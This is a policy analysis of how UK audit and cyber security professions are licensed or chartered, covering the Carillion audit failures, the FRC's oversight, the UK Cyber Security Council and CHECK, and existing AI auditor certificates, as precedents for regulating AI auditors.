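Under section 1212 of the *Companies Act 2006*, an individual or firm can act as a statutory auditor only by belonging to a recognised supervisory body and meeting its rules. HMRC's *Enquiry Manual*, a guide for tax inspectors, lists ICAEW, its Scottish and Irish counterparts and two other accountancy associations among the recognised bodies. Parliament therefore attached the licence to a list of bodies, not to one title. A licence for AI auditors could work the same way. It would not have to wait until a single body had most of the field as members, which the Privy Council's criteria for a royal charter require.

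The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the audit regulator, sets the eligibility criteria for people and firms, and the institutes apply them, according to ICAEW's *Reason for the changes and key definitions*. Individuals need a recognised qualification, and firms need registration. A firm that audits public interest entities, meaning listed companies, banks and some insurers, must also join a separate register that the FRC runs itself. The FRC can attach conditions to a firm's place on this register but usually does not publish them, so a company choosing an auditor may not know the regulator's concerns.

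Anyone who carries out a statutory audit while ineligible commits a crime. An auditor who loses eligibility partway through must resign at once and notify the company in writing, whereas an expelled surveyor can finish the job without the chartered title. The Act allows a prison sentence for falsely claiming to be a registered auditor but only a fine for auditing while ineligible.

Companies usually appoint a firm as auditor, but one person must take responsibility for the audit. Section 503 of the *Companies Act 2006* requires the individual in charge, called the senior statutory auditor, to sign the report in their own name on the firm's behalf. Parliament added this rule in 2006 to comply with a European directive.

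### Independence, information and inspection

The Act bars a company's directors and employees, and their business partners and employees, from auditing it. The same ties to the company's parent or subsidiaries also disqualify an auditor. An auditor who becomes disqualified must resign, and carrying on is a crime. The Act's list of disqualifying ties does not include reliance on the client's fees, but the FRC's Ethical Standard limits it. A firm may not audit a listed company or other public interest entity whose fees will regularly exceed 10% of the firm's income, and for other clients the limit is 15%.

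Section 499 of the *Companies Act 2006* also gives auditors a right of access "at all times" to a company's books, accounts and vouchers, and lets them demand explanations from current and former staff. Refusing to answer promptly can be a crime, and section 501 sets a maximum of two years in prison for knowingly or recklessly misleading an auditor. Companies may still withhold legally privileged material. An AI auditor usually gets only the access the developer agrees to.

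The FRC then inspects the files of individual audits at the twelve largest firms every year, and at other firms on its register every three or six years. The accountancy institutes inspect most audits of private companies, charities and pension schemes. RICS relies heavily on complaints and has no comparable programme for examining finished surveys.

When the FRC suspects a bad audit, it uses its Audit Enforcement Procedure. The FRC's *Investigation into the audit of the financial statements of Carillion plc* (2018) sets out the stages. A committee decides whether there is good reason to investigate. If so, the FRC's Executive Counsel investigates and may issue a notice with findings and a proposed sanction. The case can then go to an enforcement committee and after that to a tribunal.

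Other misconduct by accountants comes under the Accountancy Scheme, which covers only members of the participating professional bodies and their firms. The FRC can use it against a company's in-house accountants, but not against a finance director who never joined a professional body.

The chartered title and the statutory licence therefore supply different things:

| | From the chartered title | Only from statute |
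|---|---|---|
| Competence | Training, examinations and professional development | A rule on which qualifications and bodies count |
| The work | No exclusive rights | Only eligible auditors may do statutory audits |
| Independence | A code of ethics | Criminal penalties for auditing one's own employer |
| Information | No right to the client's records | Access to books and answers from staff |
| Checks | Practice Assurance reviews | FRC inspection of audit files |
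| Penalties | Discipline, up to exclusion from the institute | FRC sanctions for breaching audit requirements, and loss of the right to audit |

### What KPMG missed at Carillion

Carillion was a construction and services company that built and maintained hospitals, roads and railways, often for public authorities. It went into liquidation in January 2018 with debts of almost £7 billion, according to City AM's *KPMG*. The accountancy firm KPMG had approved its accounts without reservation every year, most recently in a report dated 1 March 2017. In July and September that year, Carillion announced provisions (money set aside for expected losses) totalling £1.045 billion, mostly on its contracts.

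All the legal safeguards applied to these audits, but the FRC found serious breaches in every audit it investigated for the 2013 to 2016 accounts. The FRC's *Summary of findings in Decision 1* gives the details for 2014 to 2016.

The largest problem was the contracts. The profit a builder reports on a half-finished hospital depends on forecasts of the final cost and of what the customer will pay, so optimistic managers can report profits the company never makes. KPMG tested selected contracts in detail but did very little work on the others, which brought in more than £1.4 billion of revenue in 2016. Even on some of the largest contracts, it accepted cost forecasts that had little evidence behind them and did not fit the contract's record so far. In the 2016 audit, KPMG identified risky contracts with more than £600 million at stake, then accepted provisions of £50.1 million as reasonable.

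KPMG also did minimal work on a form of borrowing that the accounts did not properly disclose. Under Carillion's "early payment facility", banks paid its suppliers promptly and Carillion repaid the banks later. By the end of 2016 the invoices on the facility came to £472 million. Carillion left this out of its reported borrowing, so it looked less dependent on credit than it was.

In some areas KPMG already had evidence of problems in its own files. Its pension specialists thought Carillion's assumptions would produce a liability "at the extreme weak limit", and calculated that moving some of them to the middle of the normal range would add at least £200 million to it. The audit team did not respond properly. A customer also accused Carillion of falsifying service records, and the auditors knew that work by a different KPMG team supported the accusation. They did not adequately address the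 threat this posed to KPMG's independence.

Peter Meehan, the partner in charge, also signed the 2016 report more than six weeks before his team completed some of the checks, and the audit file showed those checks as done before he signed. He sometimes told staff to record that he had reviewed papers without making sure that he had. A rule requiring a signed report works only if someone also checks that the auditors did the work.

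The FRC criticised the auditors' lack of professional scepticism, the habit of questioning what a client says, and noted that Carillion was a very important client for KPMG and for senior members of the team. It did not attribute these failures to a lack of qualifications or access. It described most of the breaches as unintentional, but made four findings that auditors had lost their objectivity and one that Meehan had acted without integrity over the record of his reviews.

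### The fines and the delay

The FRC's *Sanctions against KPMG LLP, KPMG Audit plc and two former partners* (2023) announced fines on the firm totalling £30 million, cut by 30% to £21 million for cooperation and admissions. KPMG also had to pay £5.3 million in costs and report on whether its reforms since 2017 were sufficient. The FRC fined Meehan £350,000 after the discount and excluded him from ICAEW for ten years. It fined Darren Turner, who had led the 2013 audit, £70,000 and gave him a severe reprimand, but he could stay a member.

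Without the backing of ICAEW or another recognised body, Meehan cannot lawfully sign a statutory audit, but he may still call himself an accountant and prepare accounts for clients.

The sanctions took a long time to arrive:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2017 | KPMG signs its report on the 2016 accounts |
| July 2017 | Carillion issues a profit warning, and the FRC begins enquiries |
| January 2018 | Carillion goes into liquidation, and the FRC opens an investigation |
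| August 2020 | FRC investigators complete their initial report |
| July 2022 | The FRC announces sanctions for misleading its inspectors |
| October 2023 | The FRC announces sanctions for the audits |
| May 2024 | The FRC publishes its full decisions |

More than six and a half years passed between the last audit report and the sanctions for it. The FRC (2020) aims to finish the first stage of a case within two years, depending on its size and complexity, but here the first stage took 31 months. FRC's *Publication of Final Settlement Decision Notices in respect of KPMG* (2024) first made the full reasons public. The FRC called the investigation exceptionally complex, which is plausible given the number of contracts. Still, for most of that period, other companies choosing an auditor had no published verdict on KPMG's work at Carillion.

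The cases against Carillion's executives took even longer. The FCA (2026), the financial markets regulator, fined former finance director Zafar Khan £138,900 eight years after the collapse. That was less than half of what Meehan paid for the audits alone. Former chief executive Richard Howson disputes many of the related findings, and a tribunal was due to begin hearing his challenge in February 2026.

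### False documents for the inspectors

The FRC had also inspected the 2016 Carillion audit, and KPMG staff gave the inspectors false documents. The FRC's *Sanctions against KPMG and others in connection with Regenersis & Carillion audits* (2022) reports the findings of an independent tribunal after a five-week hearing.

During the inspection, staff created meeting minutes and a paper explaining which contracts they had chosen to test, and passed these off as documents from the time of the audit. Two of them, Alistair Wright and Adam Bennett, had also misled FRC inspectors about an audit of a company called Regenersis, using a false paper on goodwill (the value of acquired businesses beyond their identifiable assets). The tribunal found that Meehan and three colleagues were party to dishonestly misleading the inspectors over the Carillion minutes. Mr Paw, a more junior member of the team,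 had unquestioningly followed instructions to create the minutes. The tribunal found that he had lacked integrity but had not been dishonest, and reprimanded him.

KPMG admitted responsibility for its staff's conduct and paid a fine of £14.4 million, reduced from £20 million. Meehan received a £250,000 fine and a ten-year exclusion from ICAEW, which now runs alongside his exclusion for the audits. The tribunal excluded the other three for seven or eight years. According to Accountancy Today's *FRC fines KPMG £14.4m and bans partners over Carillion audit* (2022), another auditor, Stuart Smith, had settled before the hearing, with a £150,000 fine and a three-year ban.

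The FRC brought this case under the Accountancy Scheme, not its audit procedure, and the tribunal relied on the duty of integrity in ICAEW's code of ethics, which comes with the chartered title. But the deception could not have happened without the inspection, which is part of the licensing system.

### Would Carillion have gone better or worse without a licence?

Licensing did not prevent bad audits of Carillion. KPMG was an approved firm, and Meehan was an eligible auditor with a legal right to see the records and a personal duty to sign. He and his team still accepted figures that suited an important client. None of the requirements for a licence tests whether an auditor will disagree with a client's managers when it matters, and it is hard to see how an entry requirement could.

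On the published account, inspection alone exposed neither the deficient audits nor the false documents. The FRC says its investigation followed enquiries it had made since Carillion's profit warning, and by then KPMG had signed four deficient audits. KPMG itself told the FRC about the false documents. These facts support only part of the argument, open to defenders of the licence, that without one there would have been no inspection to find the failure.

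The licence mattered more after the failure. It gave the FRC authority to examine several years of audit files and to penalise the firm as well as the partners. KPMG may also have come forward partly because the regulator could fine it heavily and would reduce the fine if it admitted the misconduct. With only a chartered title, ICAEW could have disciplined Meehan under its own rules, but nobody would have had a statutory duty to monitor KPMG's audits. The institute would also have had to act against one of the largest employers in its profession.

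Financial trouble set off the Carillion investigation, and that should worry an AI regulator because AI safety audits have no equivalent of the profit warning. Bad company accounts tend to come to light eventually, since a business that reports profits it hasn't made runs out of money. Inspectors of AI safety audits would have to find bad work without such a signal, and experience with company audit offers no assurance that they could.

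### Audit quality since Carillion

Regular inspections give a better idea of whether oversight works than a single collapse, which cannot show how many bad audits the licence prevents. The FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) reports that the regulator inspected 116 audits in 2025/26. It rated 79% as good or needing only limited improvements, the same share as the year before, and three as needing significant improvements, down from ten.

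| Share rated good or needing limited improvements | 2021/22 | 2024/25 | 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six largest firms | 74% | 86% | 83% |
| Other firms on the FRC's register | 22% | 38% | 46% |

Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC each scored 89% or more in both of the last two years. BDO, also among the largest six, scored 50% in both years, and the FRC called the firm's level of recurring problems unacceptable.

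The upward trend is consistent with inspection improving audits but does not prove that it does, because there is no group of uninspected firms to compare. The smaller firms have generally had less supervision and do worse, which fits too, but they also have fewer resources, which could explain the difference. Only 13 of this year's inspections were at these firms, so 46% means six audits. The FRC mostly picks risky or important audits, which could make the results look worse than typical work. This year it added a sample of lower-risk audits at the largest firms and found no significant difference in quality.

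The remaining weaknesses look similar to those at Carillion. Inspectors still find problems in areas where auditors need to challenge managers' judgement, including revenue, provisions and the value of assets. Firms that investigated their own mistakes blamed factors including familiarity with the client and too much reliance on the previous year's work.

The accountancy institutes rated 92% of the audits they inspected at the smaller firms as good or generally acceptable, against the FRC's 46%. The FRC suggests that the gap may partly reflect the size and complexity of the audits it inspects, and the two sets of ratings use different labels. But institute inspectors may also be more lenient with their own members. The published figures are not enough to tell whether they are, so if a chartered body is to inspect AI auditors, an outsider should re-inspect some of the same files.

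### The reform bill

After Carillion collapsed, governments promised to overhaul audit law. The Audit and Corporate Governance Reform Bill would have changed the definition of a public interest entity, held directors to account for their existing reporting duties and created a new regulator with stronger powers. The government dropped the bill on 20 January 2026, according to ICAEW's *Government abandons Audit Reform Bill* (2026).

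The minister, Blair McDougall, said it would "not be right" to prioritise measures that would raise costs for businesses, and pointed to better audits since 2018. Mondaq's *Audit reform* adds a third reason, pressure on parliamentary time. ICAEW was disappointed, although it agreed that audit quality had vastly improved. Three days later, shareholder and business groups wrote to the business secretary, saying the decision made companies more likely to collapse without adequate warning, according to Bloomberg Law's *UK Groups Warn Axing Audit Reform Risks More Corporate Collapses* (2026). They linked several failures since Carillion to weak audit and governance. The bill was missing from the government's legislative programme in May, according to VinciWorks' *The King’s Speech 2026 and compliance*.

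The government's argument that audits have improved is only partly convincing. They did improve under the existing law, but the firms were expecting a tougher one, and it is too early to tell how they will behave without that prospect. McDougall still intends to put the FRC on "a proper statutory footing" when parliamentary time allows. The FRC is legally a company limited by guarantee, even though Parliament's licensing system depends on it.

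Actuaries, who calculate pension and insurance risks, will not get a statutory system. The government confirmed on 30 November 2026 that the FRC's oversight of them will remain voluntary and contractual, according to Professional Pensions' *Government confirms it will not move forward with actuarial regulation reform* (2026).

The FRC has meanwhile made the changes it can without an Act of Parliament. In June it revised the Audit Enforcement Procedure to give itself more ways to deal with audit failings (Umesh, 2026, *FRC updates UK audit enforcement rules with wider resolution options*). The FRC (2026) says the new routes should allow earlier engagement and a more proportionate response. That might shorten a future case like Carillion, but it might also mean more private settlements of matters investors would like to know about.

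In September the FRC revised two standards relating to ethics, one for auditing and one for assurance, to keep them in line with the international standards on which they are based (Prickett, 2026, *FRC revises two auditing and assurance standards*). In November it published guidance on how audit firms can stay independent when they use technology, including AI, in their work (Umesh, 2026, *FRC issues guidance on AI use and auditor independence*).

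## Cyber security: chartered titles for a new digital profession

Anyone in the UK may offer most cyber security services, and the occupation is much younger than accountancy or engineering. Like AI auditing, it has fast-changing methods, too few skilled people and a confusing market in certificates. The government's attempt to turn it into a chartered profession is probably the closest British precedent for chartering AI auditors.

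### A professional body built with public money

In 2018 the UK government consulted on how to develop the cyber security profession. Respondents complained that nobody had ranked the many qualifications against one another, which left employers unsure whom to hire. The government paid for a new professional body, the UK Cyber Security Council, and a consortium led by the Institution of Engineering and Technology set it up. The Council launched in 2021 and received a royal charter in early 2022, according to the UK government's *Embedding standards and pathways across the cyber profession by 2025* (2022).

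The UK Cyber Security Council got its charter quickly. The Privy Council's criteria include a track record over a number of years and a membership that covers most eligible people, and the Cyber Security Council had not yet awarded any titles. But the government supported its application. A body for AI auditors might also get a charter quickly if ministers wanted it to have one, even if it did not meet the written criteria.

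The UK Cyber Security Council awards four titles: Associate for people starting out, then Practitioner, Principal and Chartered. Above Associate level, each title belongs to a specialism, such as incident response or security testing. Unlike a Chartered Engineer, a chartered specialist in risk management therefore cannot use the title to suggest expertise in another branch, such as security testing. The Council originally planned standards for 16 specialisms by 2025. By March 2025 it had launched six and was working on two more, according to its *Trustee Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 March 2025*.

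Like the Engineering Council, the UK Cyber Security Council leaves most assessment to licensed bodies, though it assesses Associates itself. It had four licensed bodies in 2025: CIISec, CREST, The Cyber Scheme and ISC2. Business Cheshire's *Pioneering cyber security chartership in the UK* (2023) reported that applications had opened through the first two to be licensed, CIISec and The Cyber Scheme, shortly after a ceremony for the first 100 title holders.

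The Cyber Scheme's *Transition of CTL and CTM qualifications* explains what a security tester has to do to earn a title. The applicant passes a technical exam and fills in a form giving evidence of non-technical skills. They then have an interview with other professionals or provide a written statement from someone independent. The process takes about eight weeks. Most of the interviewers work in the industry and hold the relevant title themselves.

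Title holders must then complete 75 hours of professional development every three years and follow an ethical code, according to teiss' *The Associate Cyber Security Professional registration*, an article by the Council's chief executive, Giles Grant. Security testers must also pass a recognised technical exam every three years to keep the title, according to CREST's *NCSC (CHECK)*. Chartered engineers face no such retest, but the security testers' rule shows that a chartered title can include one, and it would suit AI auditors.

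### The 2022 consultation

In January 2022, before the Council had awarded any titles, the UK government asked whether the law should back them. Its consultation paper (2022) described two ways to do this.

Regulation by activity would have barred anyone the Council considered under-qualified from essential work such as security testing, risk management or responding to attacks, whereas regulation by title would only have stopped them from using certain job titles.

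The government preferred regulation by title. It thought a licence might have merit one day, and noted that some safety work in engineering is already reserved, but considered it too early to decide. It worried that a general licence would worsen a shortage it estimated at 10,000 people a year. The title scheme would have given people already in the field until 2025 to qualify.

The consultation closed in March with 680 usable responses, 584 from individuals and 96 from organisations. Not everyone answered every question. The results on the main proposals were:

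| Proposal | Everyone | Individuals | Organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise the Council in law as the standard setter | 55% against | 57% against | 54% for |
| Explore regulation by activity in future | 55% against, 34% for | 59% against | 52% for |
| Bar under-qualified people from a specialism's work | 61% against | 64% against | 47% against |
| Have the profession regulate job titles | 46% against, 39% for | 48% against, 38% for | 44% for, 39% against |
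| Require people to meet the Council's standards before using a job title | 60% against | 64% against, 30% for | 44% for, 44% against |
| Keep a central register of practitioners | 54% against | 58% against | 57% for |
| Review people on the register periodically | 44% for, 44% against | 49% against | 68% for |

Individuals sent 86% of the responses, so the overall figures mostly show the views of practitioners, graduates and career changers, many of whom would have had to pay for an assessment and might have failed it. Organisations were more favourable to every proposal in the table, but not all of them were employers. Some sold training or certificates and could expect more business from a compulsory scheme. Respondents in both groups chose whether to take part, so neither result reliably measures opinion in the field.

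The question on job titles was whether "the profession" should regulate them, and it did not mention the law. Opposition was much higher, at 60%, on the next question, which was whether people should have to meet the Council's standards. Some of that opposition may have been to the Council itself. In their comments, some respondents doubted that such a new body could act as the formal standard setter, and others did not object to the Council setting standards but did not want it to run a statutory scheme.

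### Why practitioners objected

Some objections were about cyber security itself, which respondents thought changed too fast for government to keep up with and was too broad to standardise. They feared that fixed job definitions would make employers inflexible, and pointed out that most threats are international, so a purely British standard would be of limited use. The Engineering Council makes similar arguments about engineering.

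Respondents also worried that a formal scheme would exclude the many skilled people in the field who have no degree or certificate, and that small firms would have to pay for training. Two-thirds of respondents (67%) disagreed that regulating titles by law would *not* significantly worsen the skills shortage, and organisations and individuals mostly agreed on this.

The fear of a worse shortage is a stronger objection to a licence than to a protected title. Protecting only the title would not force anyone to stop working. It would worsen the shortage only if employers refused to hire people without the title, which seemed unlikely from their responses. Of the organisations that answered as employers, 34% said they would give priority to candidates with a recognised title and 40% said they would not. Similarly, 34% said they would pay such people more and 38% said they would not.

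These answers raise a different doubt about the scheme. A voluntary title is only worth having if customers or employers care about it, and few of those the government asked had a reason to. Among employees, 36% said they would apply for qualifications towards a recognised title, 37% said they would not, and the rest did not know.

Supporters of a recognised title hoped it would make job descriptions more consistent and reassure employers that staff had the necessary skills. Several opponents preferred to judge candidates for themselves, which a specialist employer can do. Buyers without specialists of their own most need a title, and they are probably the least likely to answer a government consultation on professional standards.

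### The decision to wait

The UK government announced in June 2022 that it would not regulate either titles or activities for the time being. Its main reasons were that the Council was at an early stage and that regulation could worsen the shortage and create barriers to entry. It would promote the Council's standards through guidance, regulators and its own purchasing, and monitor how many people adopted them. It might reconsider if uptake was too low, but it did not specify a threshold.

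The decision is hard to reconcile with the consultation paper, in which the government had argued five months earlier that grants, a charter and official endorsement would not be enough, because the same approach had been tried before in the field and "has not achieved the intended objective". It then chose much the same approach. The responses had given it a political reason to do so, but no evidence that a voluntary scheme would work better this time.

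In May 2024, the UK government promised in its *Statement from HM Government on the adoption of UK Cyber Security Council* (2024) to match its own security career framework to the Council's titles by 2025, to help its staff gain recognition, and to let departments ask that contractors' staff hold titles. Regulators of critical national infrastructure, such as energy and water, agreed to promote the Council's standards as the benchmark. Departments would be allowed but not required to ask for titled staff, and the regulators did not commit to requiring titles either.

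### Just over a thousand people

By spring 2026 the register had just over 1,000 people on it, according to Grant's article. The UK government's *Cyber security sectoral analysis 2026* (2026) estimates that firms selling cyber security in the UK employ the equivalent of about 69,600 full-time staff in security roles. On those figures, there is about one registered person for every 70 jobs. The same firms added an estimated 2,300 jobs in the past year, more than twice the number of people on the register.

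The comparison is only rough. The 69,600 is an estimate built from company accounts, web data and a survey of 230 firms, and it counts two half-time employees as one. It covers only firms that sell security products or services, so it leaves out the in-house security teams of banks, hospitals and government departments, as well as charities, universities and contractors without a registered company. Some people on the register work in those places. Because the whole workforce is larger than 69,600, registered people almost certainly make up less than 1.4% of it.

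A low figure is unsurprising for a scheme that opened to general applications only in late 2023, but the Council's trustees also reported that the register was growing more slowly than forecast. It added 386 people in the year to March 2025, up from 231 the year before. Most new registrants came through pilot schemes, because they were going to be assessors, or through routes the government paid for. There was little sign of ordinary practitioners choosing to pay for the title themselves. The technology department's fund helped 110 people with the cost of registration, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority, helped another 196.

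The licensed bodies had too few assessors, which limited how many applicants they could process, and the trustees also recorded concerns about the quality of the assessors and their assessments. Any new profession that relies on peer review will have this difficulty, since its first assessors must come from a field in which nobody yet holds the title. The problem would be worse in AI auditing, because the field is smaller and the few people able to judge a safety audit are in demand elsewhere.

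The Council also still depends on public money. The government originally planned to fund it for four years while it became self-supporting. When those years ran out, the government signed a new three-year agreement, worth up to £1 million in 2025–26 and less each year after that. In 2024–25 the Council's income was about £1.5 million, most of it from the government grant, and professional titles brought in only £223,490. Its auditors signed off the accounts in March 2026 but drew attention to a "material uncertainty" about whether commercial income would grow as forecast. They warned that if it doesn't, there may be significant doubt about the Council's ability to continue.

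A register that closes for lack of funds would leave its titles worthless, so this is a serious risk for anyone planning a similar body. The risk also gives the Council a strong interest in compulsory registration, which its trustees want for all cyber professionals. The Engineering Council, which is funded mostly by its registrants' fees, sees no need for further legislation. Each body favours the arrangement that suits its finances. That doesn't make either of them wrong, but it is a reason to examine their arguments closely.

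### CHECK: a title made compulsory by a buyer

The titles have had the most effect in penetration testing for public bodies and critical national infrastructure, where the government controls who gets the work. In a penetration test, hired specialists attack a computer system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before a criminal does. The NCSC, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, approves companies to do this testing through a scheme called CHECK.

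For years, people on a CHECK team had to pass approved exams run by industry bodies such as CREST and The Cyber Scheme. NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024, revised in November) replaced the exams with the Council's titles in security testing, requiring at least the Principal title for team leaders and at least the Practitioner title for team members. Leaders had until 31 March 2025 to get their title and existing members until 31 March 2026, but newcomers needed it when they applied (CREST, *CHECK Team Leader and Member requirements are changing*).

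Anyone who missed the deadline lost the right to work on CHECK tests until they obtained the title. A company cannot avoid this requirement by putting one qualified leader in charge of an unqualified team, because every team member must be registered with NCSC.

A tester without a title from the Council can still test an online shop's website, or work for any other private client who does not insist on CHECK, but cannot join a CHECK test of a government department's network. For a company that depends on government contracts, the title is now close to a licence, although Parliament has never passed a law about it. NCSC changed the conditions for joining its own scheme, and the first deadline fell less than five months after the revised standard came out, whereas the planned Act on fire engineers will take years.

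The switch changed the technical skill required of testers less than it might seem. They already had to pass an exam, and those with a valid pass did not have to retake it. They had to add the form and the interview or written statement. The title also brought an ethical code, compulsory professional development and a place on a public register. The switch changed more for the Council, which gained a group of people who had to apply. In the year to March 2025, 386 people joined as the team leaders' deadline approached. The Council does not say how many were testers, but the timing and NCSC's funding for 196 people suggest that the rule accounts for a good part of the growth.

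The rule works partly because CHECK has other controls around it:

- **Named responsibility.** One team leader is accountable for each test and must sign off the report, much as the senior statutory auditor signs a company audit.
- **Limits on the record.** If the customer restricts the testing, the report must say so. If the customer insists on a test that the company knows is inappropriate, the report must record the company's advice and the customer's decision.
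- **Outside inspection.** Companies must send NCSC their reports on systems classified below SECRET, and NCSC samples them at random to see whether the work meets its standard.
- **Conditions on the person and the firm.** Testers need government security clearance. Leaders must be permanent employees who work for no other CHECK company, and the company itself needs a security certificate.

The second of these would be particularly useful in an AI safety audit. A developer might give an auditor a weakened version of a model, or too little time with it, and then quote the favourable result. If the report had to list every restriction the developer imposed, a regulator or insurer could judge how far to trust the result. NCSC achieves this through contracts, without the criminal penalties that back a company auditor's right to information.

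NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Buyer's Guide* (2024) warns that CHECK membership does not guarantee that a company poses no security risk. NCSC has also not assessed whether any CHECK company can research unusual technology, such as the specialised control systems in a power station, so buyers must check such claims themselves. NCSC shares the results of its sampling only with the company concerned, so a buyer cannot find out which firms did badly.

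A government department that buys a CHECK test also has more reason to want weaknesses found than an AI developer buying a safety audit would, because the department will suffer if an attacker gets in. The CHECK rule would therefore work best for AI audits if whoever relied on the audit set the conditions, as the family courts now do for psychologists.

NCSC has extended the approach to two other schemes, where it applies to fewer people in each firm. NCSC's *CRA Scheme Standard*, for companies that audit organisations' cyber resilience, requires the head consultant to hold the Chartered title in audit and assurance. This is the closest Britain comes to requiring a chartered title for people who audit digital systems. According to NCSC's *Assured CIR updates*, firms in the upper tier of its incident response scheme must have head consultants with a Council title.

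### Attempts to put the titles into law

In November 2025 the government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill. It updates the rules on the security of essential services and extends them to more companies, including those that manage other organisations' IT systems. The Bill gave supporters of the chartered titles a chance to write them into law without reopening the 2022 argument.

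In January 2026 the committee of MPs examining the Bill received written evidence in the name of the UK Cyber Security Council, proposing changes to 12 clauses. The covering letter came from the address of The Cyber Scheme, which earns money by assessing people for the titles. The proposals mostly relied on the phrase "have regard to", which in law usually means that someone must consider something but can depart from it for good reason. A company that manages other organisations' IT would have had to show, "with regard to" the titles, that the people managing security risks or leading the response to an attack were competent. Regulators' inspectors would have needed to hold a title or be working towards one.

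The evidence said that this would not impose any single certification route, but its explanation of the clause on IT managers refers to requiring titled staff to carry out risk management. Regulators might well have read the clause that way, and cautious companies would have started hiring only from the register, which then had roughly 1,000 names. This could realistically have caused the shortage that respondents feared in 2022.

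The Commons committee rejected two related proposals from Liberal Democrat MPs, as Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill 2024-26* records. One would have made regulated organisations test their systems regularly, creating more work for security testers. The other would have made their boards oversee cyber security and take training in it. The Commons finished considering the Bill on 16 June 2026, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, and it went to the House of Lords with no statutory role for the Council.

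Baroness Northover then tried a different approach in the Lords. Her amendment, number 99 in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026), would have given the Council three legal functions:

- approving qualifications, standards and titles for security staff at regulated organisations
- monitoring whether there were enough qualified people
- auditing how far those organisations employed, or could call on, certified staff

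Regulators would have had to have regard to what the Council told them.

The amendment would not have reserved any work or protected any job title. It would mainly have exposed employers who had no certified staff, which might have encouraged them to hire some without forcing anyone out of a job. It would also have made the Council accountable to a minister for these functions, which is more oversight than a chartered body usually has. But the Council would have audited whether companies employed enough certified people while earning part of its income from certifying them, and the amendment left that conflict of interest to later regulations.

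The amendment was for debate in Grand Committee, where the Lords do not vote and a single objection blocks a change. Members therefore mostly use amendments there to get a minister's answer on the record, and an amendment without the government's agreement had little chance of passing at that stage. The Lords were debating the Bill's details in early September 2026, according to NCC Group's *What the Cyber Security & Resilience Bill means for organisations today* (2026).

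## AI auditors today: existing credentials and the laws that call for audits

NCSC could insist on titled penetration testers because a register of them already existed. A hospital that wants someone competent to check its diagnostic software has no such register of AI auditors. It will find plenty of certificates, all from private organisations that set their own requirements. People with no certificate can also call themselves AI auditors, because the name is unprotected in Britain and the main American and EU rules that call for AI audits don't protect it either.

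### Certificates for individuals

ISACA, an international association for IT auditors, launched its Advanced in AI Audit certificate in 2025. Candidates must already hold an audit or accountancy qualification. ISACA first accepted three, including its own certificate for IT auditors, and has since added others, such as Chartered Certified Accountant, according to its *Six additional global credentials now included among prerequisites*. A British chartered title can therefore already meet this requirement. Candidates also need experience of IT audit or advisory work and "some technical experience with AI systems", according to an ISACA brochure.

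The exam has 90 multiple-choice and scenario questions, according to Training Camp, which sells preparation courses. CFOtech UK lists its subjects as AI governance and risk, AI operations, and AI auditing. Holders then do 30 hours of continuing education every three years, less than half of what the UK Cyber Security Council requires over the same period. They never retake the exam, according to O*NET OnLine's *Certification*, an entry in a US database of occupations, whereas chartered security testers must keep passing theirs. Holders must also keep their older qualification active, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, so someone who qualified through an accountancy institute's title and was then expelled from the institute should lose the AI certificate as well.

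ISACA's entry rule favours auditors who have learned some AI. A machine learning researcher who has spent years testing models for dangerous abilities cannot get the certificate without first qualifying as an accountant or an IT auditor. That is reasonable for checking whether a bank follows its own AI policy, but it suits AI safety audits less well, because their conclusions depend on whether the tests would have found a dangerous ability if the model had one. A 90-question exam can show that someone knows the main frameworks, but it is a poor way to show that they can design such a test.

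Other certificates are based on the issuer's own training. The non-profit ForHumanity requires all its certified auditors to take a remote course on its certification scheme and audit manuals, according to its *Foundations of Independent Audit of AI Systems (IAAIS)*. ForHumanity says candidates then pass a series of exams and can specialise in, for example, data protection law or New York City's rules on hiring software. The certificate mainly shows that someone knows ForHumanity's method.

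BABL AI, a company that audits algorithms, teaches five courses, including one on the statistics of AI testing. Its *AI & Algorithm Auditor Certificate Program Handbook* (2024) distinguishes certificates for completing courses from its professional certification, which involves an exam and a project that lets assessors judge the candidate's own work.

The engineers' association IEEE has a programme for individuals and organisations, built around transparency, accountability, bias and privacy. The training firm Tonex sells the most direct title through its *Certified AI Auditor™ (CAA™) Certification Course*, though the course description calls the credential "Certified AI and Algorithm Auditor". The ™ sign only means that Tonex claims the name as a trade mark.

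The International Association of Algorithmic Auditors (IAAA) is the closest thing AI auditors have to a professional body. *New group aims to professionalize AI auditing* (Matsakis, 2023) reported that at its launch it planned a code of conduct, training curriculums and eventually a certification programme. It now describes itself as the only global professional body for people who audit algorithms, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *International Association of Algorithmic Auditors (IAAA)*. According to the privacy professionals' association IAPP, one of its leading members at the start was the founder of Eticas Consulting, which sells such audits. The IAAA therefore faces the risk of capture that Friedman warned about.

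ISACA, ForHumanity and BABL AI each have a code of conduct or ethics. ISACA's code allows it to investigate and discipline certificate holders, and ForHumanity requires its certified auditors to commit to its *Code of Ethics*. But a private issuer can at most withdraw its own certificate, which leaves the person free to go on auditing AI systems.

A certificate also cannot show that someone is independent of the system they audit. In August 2025 the founder of EmployJoy.ai, a hiring platform, became a ForHumanity certified auditor. The press release, *Wells Ye Earns Prestigious ForHumanity Certified AI Auditor Designation* (2025), presented the certification as support for the company's aim of fair hiring. The founder may well know the subject thoroughly, but under New York City's rules nobody who helped develop a hiring tool counts as its independent auditor, even with a certificate.

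### Accrediting the firm

Much of the existing control applies to organisations. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems, for example by assigning responsibilities and assessing risks. Certification bodies audit organisations against it. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for those bodies, including requirements for the competence of their audit teams.

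An accreditor, which in Britain is UKAS, then checks the certification body by examining its files and watching its auditors at work. The accreditor can suspend or withdraw accreditation if the audits are poor, a consequence that an individual with an exam certificate may not face. Accreditation is usually voluntary, so an unaccredited body can also sell ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, and a customer who does not look for the accreditor's mark may not notice the difference.

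Accrediting firms instead of individuals helps in a field this young, because a team can combine knowledge of audit method and model testing, which few individuals have. But if a firm loses its accreditation, its staff can start again at another firm, since nobody keeps a record of them as individuals.

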